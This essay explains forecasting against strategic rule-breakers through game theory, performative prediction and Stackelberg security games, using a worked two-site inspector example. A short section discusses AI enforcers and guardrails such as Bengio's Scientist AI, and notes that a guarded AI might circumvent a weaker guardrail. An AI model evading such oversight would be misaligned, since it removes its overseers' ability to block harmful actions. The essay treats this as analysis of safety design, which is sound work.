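# Forecasting a strategic violator while choosing the enforcer's own policy

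## What is circular about forecasting a violator?

Forecasting a strategic violator means predicting whether, where and how a party will break a rule when it acts in its own interest and adapts to enforcement. The enforcer is the person, agency or AI that chooses how to inspect, patrol or punish. Customs services, tax offices and ticket inspectors all face this problem, and so would the AI systems that some writers want to build to police dangerous technology or other AI systems. The enforcer wants to forecast the violator's choice before settling its own plans, but a careful violator looks at those plans before choosing. The forecast therefore depends on the same plans it was supposed to inform.

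### Rain and smugglers

A coastguard crew planning tonight's patrol can't treat a forecast of where a smuggler will land as fixed, because the smuggler's choice may depend on the route the crew picks. Most forecasts don't have this problem. The crew can plan around the weather service's forecast of wave height, for example, because the waves will be the same whichever route the boat takes.

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it might rain with deciding whether to speed when you are late for work and the police may be about. Each decision has two acts, two possible states of the world, four payoffs and a probability p. For rain, you can take p from the weather report and choose the act with the higher expected payoff, because going out does not change the chance of rain. The same calculation misleads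 the driver because the probability of a patrol changes when people speed. The police prefer to enforce the law when drivers break it and to save the effort when they do not. Standard decision theory assumes that the state of the world is independent of the act chosen, and a rational opponent breaks that assumption. Tsebelis called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who lived as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

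He also described how both sides keep adjusting. When the police enforce, the public stops speeding; the police then relax, the public speeds again, and the police return. No pair of fixed actions is stable. From this he drew the more surprising conclusion that, in equilibrium, a heavier fine changes how often the police enforce but not the rate of offending. In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated the underlying model, with Bianco arguing that it should be a repeated game rather than a single encounter. That objection concerns which outcome the two sides reach. Each side still responds to the other in a repeated game, so the police still can't be treated as a risk that is independent of the public's behavior, like the weather.

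The general point is older than game theory. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it was about, and that forecasts of social events differ in this respect from forecasts of natural ones (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Machine-learning researchers now use the term performative prediction for a prediction that influences its own target. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a model's input as little as possible to get a different result. This is close to the case of a violator and an enforcer.

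Economists in the 1950s distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which cannot. Keeping a forecast secret does not free an enforcer from the circularity, because the violator can see the patrols that the enforcer moves in response to the forecast. The forecast would be private in the relevant sense only if the enforcer never acted on it, and then it would be useless to the enforcer.

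### One inspector, two sites

An enforcer with fewer inspectors than places to inspect has a good reason to randomize. On the Los Angeles Metro, passengers are legally required to buy a ticket, but no barrier stops those who don't, and sheriff's patrols check tickets on trains and at stations. Tambe, Jain and colleagues built a scheduling system for these patrols. In *Game Theory for Security*, they observe that fare evaders are likely to notice and exploit any predictable pattern, and that human schedulers are poor at avoiding patterns. Their system therefore computes how likely a patrol should be to appear in each place, then uses those probabilities to draw a random schedule. The enforcer's policy here is its full plan, including the probabilities. A violator who watches for long enough can learn the probabilities but still not know where the inspector will be on a given afternoon.

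The smallest example of this circularity has one inspector and two sites, A and B. Each day the inspector visits A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c, so c fully specifies the policy. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Violator escapes | Inspector catches violator |
|---|---|---|
| Violator's payoff at A | +4 | −2 |
| Violator's payoff at B | +2 | −2 |
| Enforcer's payoff at A | −10 | 0 |
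| Enforcer's payoff at B | −3 | 0 |

A violator that stays at home gets 0. The game has the same format as the security games that Sinha, Fang and colleagues survey in *Stackelberg Security Games*. Each site has four payoffs, and the outcome depends only on which site the violator picks and whether an inspector is there. The game is not zero-sum, because the enforcer loses 10 from a missed violation at A while the violator gains only 4.

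Suppose the violator knows c. If it goes to A, the inspector is elsewhere with probability 1 − c, so its expected gain is

4(1 − c) − 2c = 4 − 6c.

If it goes to B, the inspector is elsewhere with probability c, and the expected gain is

2c − 2(1 − c) = −2 + 4c.

The violator's best response is its most profitable action given the policy. The two gains are equal when 10c = 6, or c = 0.6. Below that value the violator goes to A, and above it to B. At exactly 0.6 it is indifferent, since either site is worth 0.4. As c rises, the gain at A falls and the gain at B grows, so the better site is always worth at least 0.4. Abstaining is worth 0, so the violator never abstains. One inspector therefore cannot deter this violator and can only influence where it goes and how often she catches it.

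Now let the inspector make Crusoe's mistake. Her records show that half of all past violations took place at A and half at B, and she treats these shares as she would treat a chance of rain. Her expected loss is then

0.5 × 10(1 − c) + 0.5 × 3c = 5 − 3.5c,

which shrinks as c grows. So she stations herself at A every day and expects to lose 1.5 a day on average. The violator notices, goes to B every day, and costs her 3. She revises the forecast to "always B" and moves there, whereupon the violator returns to A and costs her 10. The records supported each forecast when she made it. Her acting on it is what made it false.

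### Single and conditional forecasts

The inspector relied on a single forecast of the violator's action, one that does not vary with the enforcer's policy. The formulas 4 − 6c and −2 + 4c instead support conditional forecasts, each of which predicts the violator's action if the enforcer adopts a stated policy. An enforcer can write down one such forecast for each policy under consideration.

| If the enforcer adopts c = | Violator's gain at A | Violator's gain at B | then the violator will go to |
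|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | −0.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | B |

Every row of this table stays true whatever the inspector does with it. If she reads the table and picks c = 0.7, the row for 0.7 still holds, and so does the row for 0.5, which she didn't choose.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic example with the same structure. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and otherwise do nothing. In the example, many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so any probability the forecaster announces is wrong. The conditional forecast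 "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right, and remains right after policymakers read it and impose distancing. Climate projections take the same form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change predicts average temperatures for each of several pollution scenarios, without predicting which scenario governments will bring about.

According to Boeken and colleagues, if one knows only the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the variable on which the forecaster conditions. The inspector must therefore condition on the probability c rather than on where she happens to be that afternoon, because the violator has learned c and responds to it. The forecast must also not reach the violator by any other route. If a colleague leaks the inspector's working papers and the violator learns from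 them that a loss at A hurts the enforcer most, its behaviour may change even though c has not, so a table that conditions on c alone is no longer enough to predict what it will do.

An inspector can check this form of forecast against events only for the policy she adopts. If she adopts c = 0.7 and keeps to it, she never finds out whether the row for c = 0.5 was accurate, although that row was part of her reason for rejecting 0.5.

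Someone still has to pick a value of c from the table. A choice rule is the procedure that turns a set of conditional forecasts into a policy. An obvious one is to take the policy with the smallest forecast loss, which leads to what game theorists call the Stackelberg policy. Another is to take any policy whose forecast loss is below some threshold.

### Strong prediction and mild action

The distinction between forecasting and choosing matters little for a ticket inspector, since nobody minds if she does both well, but it matters a good deal for AI enforcers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful yet limited system that would keep dangerous technologies under control while people worked out how to build something better. *Narrow AI Nanny* responds to the worry that such a system would itself be superintelligent and hard to control. It proposes a narrower AI police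 that would predict what terrorists and other bad actors are about to do and stop them in advance. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* limits the mandate instead. Its superintelligence (ASI) would protect people from violence and theft, guard its own monopoly on force, and otherwise leave the world alone.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go furthest in separating prediction from action. They propose a "Scientist AI" that pursues no goals and only estimates probabilities. One use would be as a guardrail. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. They hold that a system can model agents without being an agent itself. The guarded AI is a possible violator in the full sense, and they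 ask that the guardrail be at least as capable as that AI so that it cannot easily be circumvented.

These proposals are meant, to varying degrees, to combine strong prediction with mild action. This assumes that predicting and choosing are separable, so that builders can strengthen one while limiting the other. The circularity puts this in doubt, because a useful forecast of a violator already includes the enforcer's possible policies. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers.

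"Mild" can also mean two things, which the proposals do not always distinguish. Mild action is a policy restricted to small or reversible interventions, however the enforcer chooses it. A mild choice rule deliberately stops short of picking the highest-scoring policy, whatever interventions that policy contains. The wiki entry *soft optimizer* on the Alignment Forum, a technical AI safety research site, illustrates the difference with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A low-impact AI would disturb little else, but it might work as hard as it could to reduce its side effects to zero. An AI that merely optimizes mildly would settle for a good-enough plan, but that plan might still be enormous. The entry concludes that a designer should want both properties.

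The two-site example also shows that the mildness of an action is separate from the mildness of the rule used to choose it. Suppose a regulation forbids the inspector to move c more than 0.05 away from an even split. Every permitted policy is then a mild adjustment, but her choice rule is not mild, because she can search the whole band from 0.45 to 0.55 and take the best value, c = 0.55, with an expected loss of 4.5. Suppose instead that she may set c as she likes but must accept the first policy she comes across with a forecast loss of no more than 3. This choice rule is mild, but it can lead to a drastic action. For any c above 0.6 the violator goes to B and the expected loss is 3c, so all of these values pass, including c = 1, which means abandoning site B entirely.

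The first question this raises is how an enforcer can get out of the circle, and what it needs to know about the violator to do so. The second is whether an enforcer that gets out by choosing among conditional forecasts has fully optimized its policy. If it has, an AI enforcer restricted to mild actions is still optimizing, but over fewer policies.

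## Can a single forecast stay true once the enforcer acts on it?

In the two-site example, any forecast that names a single site becomes false once the inspector acts on it. Only one forecast stays true, and it gives a probability instead of a site. An inspector who settles for this forecast loses more than she has to.

### The chasing cycle

The inspector who planned from past records followed the violator from A to B and back. The table shows the same pattern round by round, this time starting from an even split, c = 0.5.

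| Round | Inspector's forecast | Her policy | Violator's best response | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | c = 0.5 | A | 5 |
| 1 | A | c = 1 | B | 3 |
| 2 | B | c = 0 | A | 10 |
| 3 | A | c = 1 | B | 3 |

Her daily loss then alternates between 3 and 10 for as long as she keeps revising her forecast. If the rounds are equally long, she loses 6.5 a day on average, which is more than she lost before she started forecasting. More data would not help, because all the records from any one round already show the same thing.

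The enforcer loses this much from the cycle only if the violator notices each move at once. While it is still going to A after she has moved there, she catches it every day and loses nothing. If it takes a quarter of each round to notice, her average loss drops to about 4.9, so chasing a slow violator can be slightly better than the even split, but only until the violator catches up.

### Fixed attack probabilities in terrorism risk analysis

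Terrorism analysts have argued in public over the same mistake. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with each. A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in 2008 and advised the department not to base decisions on it until the department had corrected its many faults.

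The method came from studies of nuclear reactor safety. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree that followed an attack through 17 stages, from the terrorists' first decision, through their choice of target and agent, to production, transport and release. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those for decisions by terrorists and by the US government. The software multiplied the probabilities along each path to get that scenario's probability, and combined it with the deaths the scenario would cause.

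This works for a reactor valve, because protecting one valve doesn't make another more likely to fail. The committee objected that terrorists watch American defenses and adjust their tactics to any weakness, so the probability that they choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The model also treated the government's own decisions as random events, which made it awkward for a government to use when choosing among those decisions.

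Five members of the committee restated the criticism for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the method before September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing airliners as the weapon, and the product would have made the risk look insignificant. Multiplying small probabilities can be valid, but these stay small however attractive and badly defended the target is. The committee proposed three replacement models. In each, the analyst enters the terrorists' objectives and the model computes which actions best serve those objectives. In one, the defender makes visible investments, the attacker responds to them, and the defender then reacts with whatever it has bought, so the model's forecasts of attacks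 are conditional on the investments.

Ezell and colleagues defended the older approach in 2010, arguing that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural or engineered hazards in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking and carries out the third. It avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacker never carries out the two attacks they rank as most likely.

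Secrecy would solve that problem, but a forecast can fail even if the attacker never sees it. In another of their cases, an attacker can choose plan A, which both sides believe has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that toll to 100,000 by defending against one plan, or to 200,000 by defending against both. An attacker acting on present knowledge picks B, so the obvious policy is to defend against B alone. Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance it learns that B would succeed and goes ahead, and a 40 percent chance it learns that B would fail and switches to A. The forecast of B can then be wrong because it was based only on what the defender knew. Defending against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the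 budget saves 576,000.

Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine data in which 46 percent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 percent of type B attacks did, which suggests strengthening defenses against A. The defender doesn't know that there are two kinds of attacker. Elite attackers, who nearly always chose A, succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and 91 percent of their B attacks. Ordinary attackers, who mostly chose B, succeeded in 5 percent and 10 percent. Both groups succeeded more often with B, so if the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The pooled percentages, though accurate for the old defenses, are a poor guide to what will happen under new ones.

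These cases show that fixed attack probabilities can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Supporters of the method could also reply that good analysts will allow for what terrorists know. In a response in the same issue of the journal, Brown and Cox argue that doing so may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. If they are right, conditional forecasts have the same problem, since a defender who doesn't know what the attacker knows will also struggle to predict how the attacker will respond to a new policy.

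Tsebelis traced the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to two different uses of the word "probability". He called one a partition frequency, such as the share of days on which it rains. Anyone who learns more about the coming weather can tell others, and everyone benefits. The other is a mixed strategy, the set of probabilities with which a rational player randomizes so that its opponent can't guess its next move. A player that reveals this information is worse off. The inspector treated her records as a partition frequency, but a forecast she could safely act on would have to be a mixed strategy.

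### The self-consistent forecast

A self-consistent forecast is one that remains true after the enforcer has responded optimally to it. To find it in the two-site example, let q be the forecast probability that the violator goes to A. The inspector's expected loss is

10q(1 − c) + 3(1 − q)c = 10q + (3 − 13q)c.

If q is above 3/13, the loss falls as c rises, so she moves to A full time and the violator leaves for B. Forecasts of 50 percent and 24 percent both fail this way. If q is below 3/13, she moves to B full time and the violator goes to A. The term in c vanishes only at q = 3/13, or about 23 percent. Every policy then has the same expected loss of 30/13, about 2.31, so she has no reason to prefer one.

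The violator must also be willing to go to A with that probability. It will randomize between the two sites only if they are equally profitable, which happens at c = 0.6. If the inspector believes the forecast q = 3/13, c = 0.6 is as good a policy as any, and if she adopts it, the violator has no reason to depart from the forecast. The forecast and the policy therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own.

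Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The violator's 3/13 comes from the inspector's losses of 10 and 3, while the inspector's 0.6 comes from the violator's gains and penalties. If a court raises the penalty for being caught from 2 to 2.5, c falls to about 0.59 in the new equilibrium, but the violator still goes to A 3/13 of the time and the inspector still loses 2.31 a day. Tsebelis found the same effect for speeding fines. The effect has a limit, which his more general theorem allows for, because a change in a player's payoffs can also change which actions that player mixes. Once the penalty exceeds about 2.83, at some values of c neither site is worth visiting, and the violator stays at home.

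The self-consistent forecast requires the violator to choose exactly the mixture that leaves the inspector indifferent, but the violator has no direct interest in doing so. At c = 0.6 it earns 0.4 at either site, so it could go to A every day and earn just as much, while the inspector would lose 4 a day until she reacted. Tsebelis argued that the same equilibrium applies to short-sighted players who switch to whichever option is better for them at the time, but such players won't necessarily reach it. The inspector and violator in the chasing cycle behave this way, and they keep cycling without ever settling at the equilibrium.

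### Repeated retraining

Machine-learning engineers run into the same loop when they retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed. A bank that predicts loan defaults may charge risky customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Customers may also change their payment habits to get a better score. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the bank could account for the effect of interest rates by conditioning its predictions on them, but the customers' strategic changes are harder to deal with.

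Perdomo and colleagues introduced the standard theory of performative prediction in 2020, and Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, set it out in compact form. Let x be the model, z a piece of data, and ℓ(x; z) the loss. Let D(x) be the distribution of data that results from putting x into use. In the two-site example, x is the inspector's c and z is the site the violator picks. Retraining means choosing the best model for the data that the last model produced:

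x<sub>t+1</sub> = the x that minimizes E<sub>z∼D(x<sub>t</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(x; z)],

where E is the expected value. The chasing cycle is an instance of this procedure.

A model x* is performatively stable if retraining leaves it where it is, so that x = x* minimizes

E<sub>z∼D(x*)</sub>[ℓ(x; z)].

It is performatively optimal if x = x* minimizes

E<sub>z∼D(x)</sub>[ℓ(x; z)].

The formulas differ only in the distribution. The stability test compares all models on the data that x* produces, while the optimality test compares each model on the data that it would produce itself. Anagnostides and colleagues match stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one side commits first and takes the other's response into account.

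Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if

ρ = Lβ/α < 1.

Here L limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and α measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the last round of retraining moved the model by a distance δ. The data then shift by at most Lδ, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βLδ. The minimum moves less when the loss curves more sharply, so it moves by at most βLδ/α, or ρδ. If ρ is below 1, each step is at most ρ times as large as the last, and the steps shrink toward zero.

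In one example, a tax office wants the number of auditors, x, to match the number of evaders, z. Evaders respond to auditors according to z = 12 − Lx, and the office's loss is ½(x − z)². Both α and β are 1 for this loss, so ρ equals L. With L = 0.5, an office that starts with no auditors and retrains repeatedly moves to 12, then 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, approaching 8. With L = 1, it alternates between 0 and 12 forever. With L = 1.5, the stable number is 4.8, but an office that starts nearby at 5 moves to 4.5, 5.25, 4.13 and 5.81, getting further away each time. Simple algebra finds a stable number in all three cases, but retraining reaches it only when L is 0.5.

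The two-site inspector is far from meeting the condition. Her loss is linear in c, so α is zero, and the violator jumps from one site to the other at c = 0.6, which no finite L can describe. A single well-informed violator will often respond this sharply. A large population with varied costs and opportunities should shift more gradually, which gives retraining a better chance. The standard theory also assumes that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This fits a violator who looks only at current patrols better than one who remembers last year's.

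Stable policies can exist even where retraining fails to find them. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study a decision-maker who minimizes an objective while keeping the chance of failure below a fixed tolerance, when the decision affects that chance. One of their applications is a filter that blocks attempts to get harmful output from a language model. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a self-consistent decision exists. Roughly, if every decision has a convex set of best replies, and these sets change without gaps as the decision changes, then at least one decision is a best reply to itself.

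Zhu and Han assume that the environment responds continuously, but the violator in the two-site example does not. Kakutani's theorem still applies to the two-site game, because at c = 0.6 the violator is indifferent and may mix the sites in any proportion, which fills the gap between "always A" and "always B". To guarantee convergence, and not only existence, Zhu and Han need a condition much like ρ < 1, under which each change in the decision produces a smaller change in the best reply. This condition is easier to satisfy when decisions only weakly affect the environment.

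### How hard stable and optimal policies are to find

Retraining fails when ρ reaches 1, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that, in general, a better algorithm is very unlikely to find a stable point efficiently. Finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. An efficient method for one of them would also find Nash equilibria in general games efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

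The hard cases include some simple-looking problems, with the tax office's squared loss and a response that is linear in x, but with many interacting numbers in place of one. How close ρ can be to 1 in a hard case depends on the accuracy required. If the solution may miss exact stability by 0.001, by Anagnostides and colleagues' measure of error, some hard cases have a ρ of at most about 1.07. If ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller margin than that, efficient algorithms still exist, including one in the same paper. The change from easy to hard is therefore abrupt, and it happens slightly above 1.

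An engineer might try to get back below the boundary by raising α with a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. The engineer may then find a stable point that solves a different problem from the intended one.

Optimal points are no easier to find in general. In strategic classification, people change their features at some cost to get a better decision from a classifier, as the bank's customers do. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the best classifier in this setting is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm exists. A common fallback is local search, which makes small changes to a classifier until no such change improves it. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that even finding a classifier at which this search would stop is PLS-hard when each change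 alters a single label. PLS is a class of local search problems in which every step is an improvement but the search may take an impractical number of steps.

These results all concern the worst case. A few lines of algebra still solve the two-site game, and many real enforcement problems have structure that makes them easier. But an enforcer with thousands of sites and clever violators can't assume that retraining, or any other general-purpose method, will reach a self-consistent forecast in reasonable time.

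### Why a true forecast is not enough

Even if the enforcer finds a self-consistent forecast, the resulting stable policy may have a higher expected loss than an optimal policy, and by definition it can't have a lower one. In the two-site example, the self-consistent forecast leads to a loss of 2.31, while an enforcer who commits to the best policy can reduce the loss to about 1.8.

An example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* shows where the difference comes from. The loss is z(θ² + 1), where θ is the model's single parameter and the average of z is the square root of a₁θ + a₀. For any fixed positive average of z, the expected loss is smallest at θ = 0, so θ = 0 is stable. But if a₁ and a₀ are positive, the average of z rises with θ. Moving θ slightly below zero then reduces that average roughly in proportion to the move, while θ² grows only with the move's square, so the expected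 loss falls. Retraining can't find this improvement because each step holds the current data fixed and chooses the model that best fits them.

There are still practical reasons to settle for a stable policy. An enforcer can verify that a policy is stable by adopting it, observing how violators behave, and checking that no other policy would do better against that behavior. To verify that a policy is optimal, she would need to know how violators would respond to every alternative. Under certain assumptions, a stable policy is also close to an optimal one, so she may lose little by settling for it. This second reason does not apply to the inspector, because her violator responds so sharply to her policy.

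In some cases, more than one forecast is self-consistent. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker is very unsure which attacks would work and attempts whichever one the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking then predicts the attack correctly, even one that puts the deadliest attack first, so a random-number generator would be as accurate as a panel of experts.

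## How do conditional forecasts lead to the enforcer's best policy?

An enforcer finds the Stackelberg policy by choosing the policy whose conditional forecast has the smallest loss. In the two-site example, this means inspecting A just over 60 percent of the time and losing about 1.8 a day. The inspector can find this policy with a few lines of algebra if she knows the violator's payoffs, or by asking a good forecaster ten questions if she doesn't.

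### Committing to a policy

The usual model is the Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm gains an advantage over its rival if it can commit to a production quantity. In the security version, the enforcer commits to a policy. The violator observes it, including the probability that each site is guarded, and then goes to the most profitable site. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two working systems that use this model. One places police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns air marshals to US flights.

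The enforcer commits to probabilities, and randomizing helps only if the violator knows those probabilities but not where the enforcer will be that day. Suppose the inspector sets c = 0.6 but the violator can see each morning where she has gone. It then goes to the other site, so she loses 3 when she is at A and 10 when she is at B. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, more than the 3 she would lose by staying at A every day.

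Commitment also requires the inspector to pass up short-term gains. If c is slightly above 0.6, the violator goes to B every day, and the inspector knows it, so she could catch it for certain on any given day by going to B. But if she did this regularly, c would fall below 0.6 and the violator would go back to A, where it does more damage.

At c = 0.6 the violator is indifferent between the sites, and the inspector loses 4 if it chooses A but only 1.8 if it chooses B. Game theorists usually assume that the violator breaks such ties in the enforcer's favor. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the enforcer can generally make the violator strictly prefer that choice by changing her policy slightly. At c = 0.601, site A is worth 0.394 to the violator and site B 0.404, so it chooses B, and the inspector loses 1.803. At c = 0.6001 she loses 1.8003. She can therefore get as close to 1.8 as she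 likes without the assumption about ties, which is needed only to ensure that a best policy exists. Without it, she could always improve slightly on any c above 0.6 by moving closer to 0.6.

### One linear program for each violator action

Finding the best policy directly is awkward because the enforcer's loss jumps when the violator switches sites. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) published a method that avoids this problem, and *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) describes it as divide and conquer. For each action the violator might take, the enforcer considers only the policies under which that action is a best response and finds the one with the smallest expected loss. She then adopts the best of the policies she has found.

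Each of these steps is a linear program, a problem in which one minimizes or maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the enforcer carries out plan i, such as sending the inspector to site i. For a chosen violator action a, the enforcer must

minimize Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> loss(i, a)

subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> gain(i, a) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> gain(i, a′) for every other action a′,

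where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Here loss(i, a) is the enforcer's loss and gain(i, a) the violator's gain when plan i meets action a. The constraint keeps the enforcer among policies for which the forecast "the violator will do a" is true. Within that set the violator's response never changes, so there are no jumps.

The inspector has three programs to solve, because the violator can go to A, go to B or stay at home.

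| Violator action | Policies that make it a best response | Best of these policies | Inspector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | c from 0 to 0.6 | c = 0.6 | 4 |
| Go to B | c from 0.6 to 1 | c = 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Stay at home | none | none | none |

If the violator goes to A, the loss is 10(1 − c), so the inspector wants c as high as possible without driving it to B. If it goes to B, the loss is 3c, so she wants c as low as possible without letting it return to A. Both programs give c = 0.6 but with different forecasts, and she prefers the forecast of B. The third program has no solution because one inspector can't deter this violator.

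The third program has a solution only when the penalty for being caught exceeds about 2.83. At a penalty of 3, any c between about 0.571 and 0.6 keeps the violator at home, and the inspector loses nothing. An enforcer who uses this method doesn't have to decide in advance whether to deter violations or divert them, because comparing the two is part of the method.

Conitzer and Korzhyk also merged the separate programs into one, in which the enforcer randomly draws a plan for herself together with a recommended action for the violator. The constraints require that the violator never gains by ignoring the recommendation. They proved that there is always an optimal solution with a single fixed recommendation, so the merged program gives the same answer as the separate ones. It was also faster on most kinds of randomly generated games with 50 actions on each side, although early tests suggested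 that it would not scale well to larger games.

The merged program shows why commitment helps. Adding the requirement that the enforcer, like the violator, never wants to depart from her plan makes the solutions correlated equilibria, which include every Nash equilibrium. An extra requirement can't improve the best solution, so an enforcer who commits does at least as well as she would in any equilibrium without commitment, given the usual assumption about ties. In the two-site example, commitment removes the requirement that she not want to follow the violator to B.

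The method solves one program per violator action, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. But the table can be enormous. An agency with ten patrols and 100 sites can assign the patrols in about 17 trillion ways. If any patrol can cover any one site, the agency can choose 100 coverage probabilities, one per site, that add up to no more than ten, instead of choosing a probability for every assignment.

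### What the forecasts are worth

An enforcer with no forecast can adopt a worst-case policy, which minimizes her largest possible loss. The inspector loses 10(1 − c) if the violator goes to A and 3c if it goes to B. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at c = 10/13 (about 0.77), where she loses 30/13 (about 2.31) whichever site the violator picks. To work this out, she needs to know how much she loses from a violation at each site, but nothing about the violator.

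Conditional forecasts reduce the enforcer's daily loss from the worst-case 2.31 to 1.8, a drop of about 0.51, or 22 percent. The self-consistent forecast does not reduce her loss, because under that forecast every policy, including the worst-case policy, gives her the same loss of 2.31.

The forecasts are valuable only because the violator's interests are not exactly opposed to the inspector's. She minds a violation at A more than three times as much as one at B, while the violator gains only twice as much from it, so she can steer the violator toward B with less coverage of A than under the worst-case policy. If the game were zero-sum, with the violator gaining 10 from an undetected violation at A, 3 from one at B, and nothing if she caught it, the violator would be indifferent between the sites at c = 10/13, and the Stackelberg policy would be the same as the worst-case policy. In any zero-sum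 game, the violator's best response is whatever hurts the enforcer most, so forecasting that response cannot improve on the worst-case policy.

The gap can be larger than in the two-site example. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with three targets and one guard, in which the attacker values all three targets equally. The defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing if it escapes. Her worst-case policy covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees her 6/11, or about 0.55. If she knows the attacker's preferences, she can cover each target about one third of the time, but the third slightly less than the others. The attacker then chooses the third target, and she earns almost 1.

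### When commitment changes the coverage

In the two-site example, the Stackelberg policy and the Nash equilibrium both have c = 0.6. The inspector's loss differs between them only because the violator behaves differently at the tie. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the two policies often match in security games, and why.

They proved that an enforcer's Nash policies are exactly the policies that hold the violator's best available gain to the lowest possible level. In the example, that level is 0.4, at c = 0.6. They also proved that every Stackelberg policy has this property if a patrol able to cover a group of sites can also cover any part of that group. Suppose a policy leaves the violator with more than the minimum gain. The enforcer can then rearrange coverage so that the violator's favorite sites all get a little more but remain its favorites. This lowers the enforcer's loss, so the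 original policy wasn't the best. At c = 0.7, the violator earns 0.8 at B. Lowering c to 0.6 puts more coverage on B, which cuts the violator's gain to 0.4 and the enforcer's loss from 2.1 to 1.8.

When each patrol can cover any single site, the Stackelberg policy is usually unique as well. The exception is when a site would give the violator exactly the minimum gain even if it were certain to be inspected. Neither site in the example would, since a violator that is sure to be caught gets −2. An enforcer in such a game can use the same coverage whether or not the violator can observe it.

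Air marshals don't meet the flexibility condition, because they have to fly complete tours that return to where they started. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but attackers would have to believe that she wouldn't intervene in a hijacking. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one marshal and four flights, which form two tours of two flights each. Flights 1 and 2 are in the same tour. If flight 1 is attacked, the defender gets 10 with the marshal aboard and 9 without her, while the attacker gets 2 and 5. If flight 2 is attacked, the defender gets −2 with the marshal aboard and −3 without her, while the attacker gets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack flights 3 or 4.

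The Stackelberg policy sends the marshal on the second tour half the time, protecting two flights that the attacker would not target. If she flew the first tour any more often, flight 2 would become the better target. With an even split, the attacker picks flight 1 and the defender gets 9.5. Without commitment, the marshal has no reason to fly the second tour, so she always flies the first. The attacker then switches to flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

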